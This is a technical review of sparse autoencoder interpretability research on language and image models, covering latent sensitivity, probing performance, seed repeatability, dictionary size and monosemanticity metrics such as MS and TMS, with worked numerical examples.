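A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents active on each input, so a latent can become inactive merely because others have larger values. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when a text is paraphrased. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and focused on rare latents, those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs.

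The average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

Allowing more latents makes them less reliable. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because a larger k moves the cutoff to where scores are close together. Suppose the highest scores for an input are 2.0, 1.5, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. With k = 2, the last latent selected is 1.19 ahead of the next, so a small change in wording won't displace it. With k = 3, it is only 0.01 ahead, and almost any change could displace it.

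In their SAEs, the share of inputs with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10 per cent at k = 32 to 54 per cent at k = 128. The active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest from it. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because at high k the lowest of the k scores is often negative, and the ReLU then sets a weak latent to zero whatever the other latents do.

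To make latents respond more consistently to paraphrases, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss. For each latent that is active on the original text, the term penalises the SAE unless the latent's score on the paraphrase is well above those of the latents just below the cutoff. On held-out texts, the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Simply widening the gap at the cutoff had lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error. On a Qwen model, where sensitivity was already 0.929, the added term raised it by only 1.7 points, and on Gemma sensitivity fell by 0.8 points. Even on GPT-2, rare latents still dropped out on nearly half of the paraphrases, although some of them may respond to particular wordings, in which case dropping out is correct.

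Tian and colleagues found the opposite relationship with L0, with slightly higher sensitivity when more latents were active. The two results may be compatible, because Tian and colleagues mostly used the examples that activated a latent most strongly, which are usually far from any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations. Huang and colleagues also computed sensitivity on a single averaged vector for each text, although their SAEs were trained to reconstruct individual tokens, so their figures may not hold for tokens.

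### Detecting known concepts

If latents track concepts well, they should be good inputs for a classifier, especially when training data is scarce or unreliable. A classifier that uses a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise than one that weighs thousands of raw dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page.

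Each text is represented by Gemma-2-9B's embedding of its last token. The SAE probes apply sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. The ordinary probes use the raw embedding, with logistic regression or one of four other standard methods. The measure is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

For the first three conditions below, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best probe for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test results. Choosing by test results would have favoured whichever set of options had more probes. For the last two conditions, where validation data would be misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

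| Condition | Set-up | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Worse on average |

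An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. The SAE probes used the maximum of each latent over all tokens in a text, and the comparison probes used the maximum of each raw dimension, which means little when the axes are arbitrary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets, and on 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens sensibly.

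These results are only weak evidence against the readability of single latents. An ordinary probe learns the exact concept from labelled examples and can use information that the SAE discards. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect set of features might help only slightly.

In one of their cases, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. It could still do well on Tian and colleagues' test, because passages written to resemble English examples will also be in English. A latent can therefore be highly sensitive to similar texts without activating on everything its label describes.

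Sometimes the label is wrong even though the latent tracks a concept well. The best latent for detecting Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Answerability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested an abstract concept, whether a question is answerable. They searched a Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 latents for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. The best latents were about 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 90 per cent for an ordinary probe.

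The latents and the probe were then tested on equations, some of which were unsolvable because they contained an unknown variable, and on questions asking for the age of a person whom the model might not know. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents also did well on the questions about people, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve transfer beyond that of the best single latent.

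Good latents existed for the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had often not found them. The label "unanswerable question" would therefore be too broad for the best SQuAD latent. The SAE may not be the cause, since the ordinary probe also transferred unevenly, and Gemma may have no single direction for answerability across all these tasks.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. They reply that the failures all involve concepts the researcher specified in advance, while SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. Their examples of success include finding which concepts predict how many people click on a headline and which concepts a language model represents while doing addition.

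This defence is plausible. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks can't train a probe until they have a concept to label. An SAE supplies candidate concepts, and the researcher can then check the promising ones with a better detector, such as a language model that reads the headlines. A latent can suggest the right hypothesis even if it misses many cases.

Low sensitivity can still lead a researcher to overlook a weak but real effect. In the table at the start of this section, the correlation between the latent and the concept is 0.61. If the latent's errors are unrelated to the outcome, its correlation with the outcome is only 61 per cent of the concept's. Absorption could do more harm because its gaps aren't random. If the best-known protests each have their own latent, a general "protest" latent may be inactive on the headlines that attract the most clicks.

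Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in datasets. They began to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset after examining a latent that responds to ungrammatical text, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the dataset's labels. They used another latent, which responds mainly to punctuation, to find that the machine-written texts in a dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems. They concede that SAEs have one theoretical advantage, which is that an SAE probe can separate several features while an ordinary classifier picks out a single broad one.

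Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs supports using them to generate hypotheses more than it supports trusting a latent's label. They define a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and a "living room" latent that doesn't activate for French living rooms fails that definition for the concept in its label.

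## Whether a second training run finds the same dimensions

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If runs with different seeds learn the same dictionary, its directions probably reflect something about the embeddings. If they learn different but equally readable dictionaries, each is only one possible description of the embeddings, and a latent for legal citations, for example, may not be a unit that the model uses. In SPINE's earlier word vectors, most of a word's nearest neighbours changed from one run to the next, which raises the same concern.

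### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no inherent order, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. To compare two runs, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between every dictionary direction in the first and every direction in the second. Here are made-up values for two runs with three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
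| A2 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule pairs each A latent with the most similar B latent. All three A latents then have a partner with similarity above 0.7, but A1 and A3 have the same partner. A one-to-one assignment uses each latent once, and the Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.07. At a threshold of 0.7, two of the three pairs now count as shared. At 0.8 only A1's pair does, and at 0.35 all three do.

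The choice of rule matters little in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found essentially the same share of common latents with either rule. The threshold matters more. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above what chance would give in hundreds of dimensions, but still fairly loose. In the toy dictionary from the first section, "animal" and the diagonal, "large animal", have a cosine of 0.71, so this threshold would treat them as the same latent.

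Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion. They matched the encoder directions and the dictionary directions separately and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text in the same order and varied only the initial weights. The SAEs shared just 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent, though we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the larger model and how much from the larger dictionary.

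Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

The unmatched latents were less interpretable on average, but many had good descriptions, so a single run can miss an interpretable latent that another run finds. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description scored 0.87 at distinguishing passages that activated it from passages that didn't. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, and its description was about characters embedded in longer words.

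In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, using a billion tokens of web text. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a dictionary direction whose cosine similarity to that latent's direction was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

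This looks much better than 42 per cent, but the two results don't contradict each other, because this criterion ignores the encoder, the dictionaries were half as wide, and the embeddings came from a different part of a different model.

The design of the SAE strongly affects whether a second run finds the same dimensions. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

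| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The old ReLU design is the most repeatable and has the worst reconstructions. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully account for its repeatability, because ReLU with an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 32 but has far fewer unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs did, and that raising k reduced agreement.

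The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the share of unstable latents from 22 to 9 per cent at an early GPT-2 layer but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent at a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

### What stays the same when latents don't

Unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction than stable ones. In GPT-2, they were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable group then had more total activity, but removing it did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

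Stable and unstable latents also have different descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to "Tor" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88 per cent of the time from their descriptions alone.

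Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but their directions occupy a similar region of the embedding space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes along which one run's unstable directions vary, and these axes accounted for other runs' unstable directions almost as well as its own. The researchers suggest that the unstable directions differ between runs but lie within a shared subspace, much as the original and rotated axes in the first section both described the cat, the bus and the whale.

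They tested this idea on synthetic embeddings with 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and found that features that share a subspace can have unstable latents. The SAEs recovered the 80 features outside the plane in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found roughly the same plane.

The evidence that it does so in GPT-2 is weaker. The subspace there is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Two subspaces that large would overlap substantially even if they were unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

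Repeatability does reveal one problem that interpretability scores don't. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high interpretability scores, but few were stable across seeds. This is a little surprising if, as Heap and colleagues argue, random networks pass on regularities in the text, since those regularities don't depend on the SAE's seed. Still, the result suggests that a latent's repeatability provides information about the trained model that a high interpretability score doesn't.

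### More training data

Longer training improves agreement, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text with a reference trained on 500 million, using Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They matched latents by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. On Gemma, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2 to 17 to 29 per cent for BatchTopK SAEs, and from 28 to 41 to 47 per cent for ReLU SAEs. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close to the reference's with much less data, so good scores on those tests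 don't show that the latents would stay the same with more training data.

Without the threshold, far more latents count as matched, but matched latents can have different meanings. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and dictionary matchings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK latents. In a ReLU example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, a latent for medical topics had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

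These figures probably don't measure agreement between different seeds, which might be lower. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. With thousands of latents, these matches would be extremely unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

It is also unclear whether more data or longer training produced the gain. Ghosh and colleagues say they fixed the number of training steps, but they also say they used each embedding once, in batches of a fixed size. In that case, a run with a hundredth of the data would have had a hundredth of the steps.

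### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even if every seed gave the same dictionary, a researcher would still have to choose its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They compared ReLU SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, and two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

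They first inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented much the same thing, and the two together counted it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller GPT-2 SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents compared with the one with 768. One of them responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3.

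Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity objective, which favours one latent for "blue square" over separate ones for "blue" and "square", as it favoured "large animal" in the toy dictionary.

To take such combinations apart, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is a fairly easy test because the four wrong options were random latents.

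The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the dictionary directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of a typical direction in 768 dimensions. Nearly half the variance remains unexplained, so the listed parts do not fully account for the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues show that many latents can be divided further, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

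### Making runs agree

One remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, its latents were more repeatable than those of a standard SAE, with almost the same explained variance. Its automated interpretability score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the standard SAE. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

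Another is to restrict where the directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, did this for image models. They trained TopK SAEs on the embeddings that DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, gives to patches of photographs from the ImageNet collection. Across four seeds, the average cosine after one-to-one matching was only 0.54. (This is an average similarity, so it isn't comparable with a share of matched latents.)

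In their alternative, each dictionary direction d is a weighted average of actual embeddings:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + e, with every w ≥ 0 and the weights summing to 1

Averaging over all the training embeddings would take too much computation, so the points c are 32,000 cluster centres that summarise them. The correction e, whose length is limited, lets a direction move slightly outside the region that averages of these points can reach. This method raised the average cosine between runs to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent.

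Some of this agreement may come from the training setup. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, and the centres stay fixed. If every run used the same centres, all the runs started with the same dictionary. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the dimensions are meaningful, since two runs with the same seed agree perfectly whatever they learn.

Fel and colleagues have some independent evidence that their directions are better. They made collages of four objects each and tested whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent with the correction term and 81 per cent for TopK. The sets had between 9 and 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, which makes the gain more impressive. The method may not carry over easily to language, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't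 get competitive reconstructions with it on text embeddings.

### Agreement between models

Agreement between seeds shows only that SAEs repeatedly find the same latent in one model's embeddings, and that latent could reflect a quirk of the model. A concept is more likely to come from the images or text if models with different designs and training objectives all represent it. But a latent that appears in only one model isn't necessarily an error, because the other models may not represent the concept.

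Cosine similarity can't test this directly, since each model has its own coordinates. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one SAE on three image models, again with ImageNet photographs. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from pairs of images and texts), and a vision transformer trained to classify images. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but all three share one set of latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder computes the latents for an image, and the three dictionaries use them to reconstruct the embeddings of all three models.

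Thasarathan and colleagues report shared latents for colours, textures, parts and whole objects. They find a strong correlation between how widely the models share a latent and how important it is for reconstruction. They also report some features specific to DINOv2.

Agreement across models in a jointly trained SAE is weaker evidence than agreement among three separately trained SAEs, because the joint training objective rewards latents that work for every model. Agreement also doesn't show that the models learned the concept, since a colour is present in the pixels and even untrained networks might pass it on. Thasarathan and colleagues also found shared latents that did not appear in SAEs trained on one model at a time. These could be real concepts that the separate SAEs missed, or combinations that exist only because the models had to share a code.

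## Image encoders

Fel et al. and Thasarathan et al. trained their SAEs on image models, whose single dimensions researchers had studied for years before anyone used SAEs. In convolutional networks, the older kind of image model, each dimension of a layer is called a unit and has a value at every position on a coarse grid over the picture, so researchers can check whether a "lamp" unit is active on the lamp itself or somewhere else in the room.

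### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this check into a count of readable units:

1. They collected images with labelled regions for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes.
2. For each unit, they found the threshold that its values exceed at 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold.
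4. They compared this region with each concept's labelled region. The score is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, summed over the images.
5. A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for its best-matching concept. The measure for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit is active at 5,000 of a million positions and the concept covers 20,000, an overlap of about 960 positions is enough. That is less than a fifth of the unit's region, though still almost ten times the overlap expected by chance. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

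In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that single high-level units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation, which loses no information, to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. The number of concepts that individual dimensions detected fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

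The learned axes of this layer are therefore more interpretable than random axes, as we would expect of a privileged basis, but they may not be the most interpretable axes available. Tripling the layer's width produced many more detectors, but widening it further, up to 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models have more readable units. This seemed plausible because larger models have more room to give each feature its own unit. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on a million images and others on 400 million. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it most strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more, a choice that guessing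 would get right half the time.

People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. This was the easiest version of the task, because the two new images were among the most extreme. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead, performance dropped sharply. As with the neurons of language models, people learn little from top examples about the rest of a unit's range.

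They also checked whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This shows that a dimension can be sparse without being readable, as the SPOWV word vectors had already suggested. It doesn't count against SAEs, because they learn new directions rather than select existing units that are rarely active.

Image models have since moved towards transformers, whose residual streams have no privileged basis, and researchers have shifted from counting interpretable units to training SAEs. For example, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to DINOv2, image generators and language models that accept images in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*.

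### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the most widely used measure for image latents, the Monosemanticity Score (MS), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions to give each image an embedding similar to that of its caption. MS measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, according to a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, and needs no labels or descriptions.

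For each latent, they first rescale its activations so that the lowest over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. With aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ for the cosine similarity between the separate encoder's embeddings of images n and m, the score is

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but then a latent active on 3 per cent of images could never score above 0.001. The reported scores fit only this version.)

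Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0.2 on one of a car. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the car photograph. The parrot pair has a weight of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is (0.64 + 0.02 + 0.016)/1.16, or 0.58. An unweighted average would be 0.33.

A latent can have a low MS because its images show several distinct concepts or because they share only a loose one. If half of a latent's images are parrots and half are cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0 between them, its score is about 0.4. A latent for a single loose concept whose images all have a similarity of 0.4 gets the same score, though only the first latent is polysemantic. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has separate measures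 for how clear the examples' common theme is and whether they contain several distinct meanings.

To compare MS with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the top 16 images of two dimensions and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority answer was used. When the two dimensions' MS differed by less than 0.1, the majority chose the dimension with the higher MS 56 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. This rose to 81 per cent for differences between 0.3 and 0.4, and to more than 93 per cent for the largest differences.

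This is good evidence that MS tracks how similar a set of images looks, but not quite evidence that people can name what the images have in common, because the question was about similarity. A latent for stripes would activate on zebras, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, which look rather different even though the theme is obvious.

### Latents against original dimensions

These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of about 20 on CLIP's final embedding, which has 768 dimensions:

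| Dimensions scored | Best MS | Average MS | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| SAE, same width | 0.82 | 0.16 | 67% |
| SAE, 4 times wider | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74% |
| SAE, 16 times wider | 0.91 | 0.19 | 78% |
| SAE, 64 times wider | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78% |

Even an SAE no wider than the embedding has much higher scores than the original dimensions, and about 90 per cent of its latents score above them. Pach and colleagues conclude that the sparsity objective itself separates concepts, without extra dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues' results with small dictionaries suggested the same for language models.

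However, the score puts the original dimensions at a large disadvantage. They take positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an average image has a weight of about 0.5 rather than 0. If a dimension's values follow a bell curve over 50,000 images, an image three standard deviations above the mean has a weight of only about 0.86. The few hundred top images then have almost no influence, even if they all show parrots, and the score is close to the average similarity of all pairs of images. Pach and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The original dimensions' scores averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, so the best and the worst were practically the same.

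A fairer test would set all but the largest values of each original dimension to zero, so that the dimension is active on as many images as a typical latent. The human study included original dimensions, but its results don't separate them from the latents. The original dimensions are probably less readable, since CLIP's embeddings have no privileged basis, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.16 doesn't show how much less. That gap also falls in the range, 0.1 to 0.2, where people agreed with MS only 66 per cent of the time.

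The effect of width is also less clear than the best scores suggest. The average score peaks at four times the original width and then falls, although the number of high-scoring latents keeps growing. With 49,152 latents and about 22 active per image, the average latent is active on about 22 of 50,000 images. Some are presumably active on just two or three, and a latent that is active on just two nearly identical photographs can get a perfect score.

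Sparsity has a stronger effect. In one set of Matryoshka SAEs, the average score was 0.07 with 50 latents active per image, 0.16 with 20, 0.19 with 10 and 0.37 with only one. Explained variance fell from 75 to 31 per cent over the same range. An SAE with one active latent per image does little more than sort images into clusters, so we would expect the images within each cluster to look alike.

MS is therefore higher for narrow concepts. A latent for "bird" may be just as monosemantic as one for "parrot", but it scores lower because its images are less alike. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with groups of latents sized to match the levels of biological classification. The first group, which has to reconstruct the embeddings on its own, had an average score of 0.06, and the last and most specific group had 0.24.

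They also argue that different latents capture different concepts, because two latents in a 12,288-latent SAE rarely share any of their top 16 images. About 16,000 of the 75 million pairs share at least one. But about as many pairs would overlap if each latent's 16 images were picked at random from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Two latents for parrots could also easily have different parrot images in their top 16, so low overlap is weak evidence of distinct concepts.

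### Changing a latent to test its meaning

In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on vision transformers' embeddings of image patches. They treated a latent's apparent meaning as a hypothesis to test by intervention, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such tests are needed because the images that most activate a latent can form a coherent set even if the latent doesn't affect the model's output.

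Pach and colleagues changed single SAE latents in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They inserted the SAE after CLIP's image encoder and set one latent to a chosen value for every patch. In one test, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. The higher they set a "pencil" latent, the more the poem was about pencils. When they lowered a "knife" latent, LLaVA's description of a cutting board left out the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

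They chose those latents by hand, but they also tested the first 1,000 latents in the dictionary. They asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word, then measured the similarity between that word and the latent's top images in CLIP's embedding space. The average similarity was 0.21 without steering and 0.26 with it. Photographs had an average similarity of 0.28 to the correct class name and 0.19 to a random one, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered answer and a correct name.

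This is decent evidence that, for LLaVA, the directions represent roughly what their top images suggest. It is weaker evidence that the SAE was needed, because the experiment didn't test other directions for comparison. Adding the average embedding of several pencil photographs might work just as well.

### How anisotropy inflates the score

MS depends on the encoder used to compare the images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between images in three models. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2, which also learns from images and text, and 0.07 in DINOv3, which learns from images alone. CLIP's embeddings cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated photographs have fairly similar embeddings. The scores were highest when computed with CLIP,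 lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part and a part of its own:

e′ = √c · u + √(1 − c) · e

where u is the common direction and e is perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity of two images is then c + (1 − c)s, where s is the similarity of their own parts. MS is a weighted average of similarities, so it changes in the same way:

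MS′ = c + (1 − c) · MS

If the images' own parts are on average unrelated, c is the average similarity between images. Here are the scores that each judge would give to the parrot latent above, with a true score of 0.58, and to a latent whose images have nothing in common:

| Judge | c | Parrot latent | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
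| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

With CLIP as the image encoder, a meaningless latent scores almost as high as a good one does with DINOv3. The difference between the two latents' scores is also smaller with CLIP (0.28) than with DINOv3 (0.54).

The formula fits Pach and colleagues' results fairly well. Their original dimensions averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a CLIP model. From this, the formula predicts that the same change of judge should raise the average for the SAE four times as wide as the embedding from 0.23 to 0.59, and the reported value is 0.62. This suggests a simple correction to the score, subtracting the judge's average similarity c and dividing the result by 1 − c.

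### Judging latents by other latents

Filus and Pokuciński's remedy is a score that needs no judge, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), named after Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in training. To score a latent, they take up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active. For each pair, they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, and they average the results.

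Suppose a "wings" latent is active on two photographs. The first also activates "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and the second also activates "beak", "feathers" and "branch". The photographs share three of the five latents, so the pair scores 0.6. If photographs of a boat and a guitar each activate four latents and share only one, the pair scores 1/7, or about 0.14.

The new score, TMS, shows smaller differences between the models than MS does. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models, with various designs, widths and values of k. When each SAE was scored using the model it was trained on, MS was highest for CLIP in all 18 cases, while TMS was highest for CLIP in 13 and for BLIP2 in the other five. The true differences are unknown, so the smaller ones aren't necessarily more accurate. None of their tests used human judgments.

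The main assumption behind TMS is that a latent with one meaning is active alongside the same other latents each time. This works for a latent for wings, which appear with beaks and feathers, but not for a "red" latent, which could be active on fire engines, strawberries and sunsets that share no other latent. "Red" would score close to the minimum despite having a single meaning. The assumption also fits poorly with the sparsity objective, which works best for concepts that seldom occur together.

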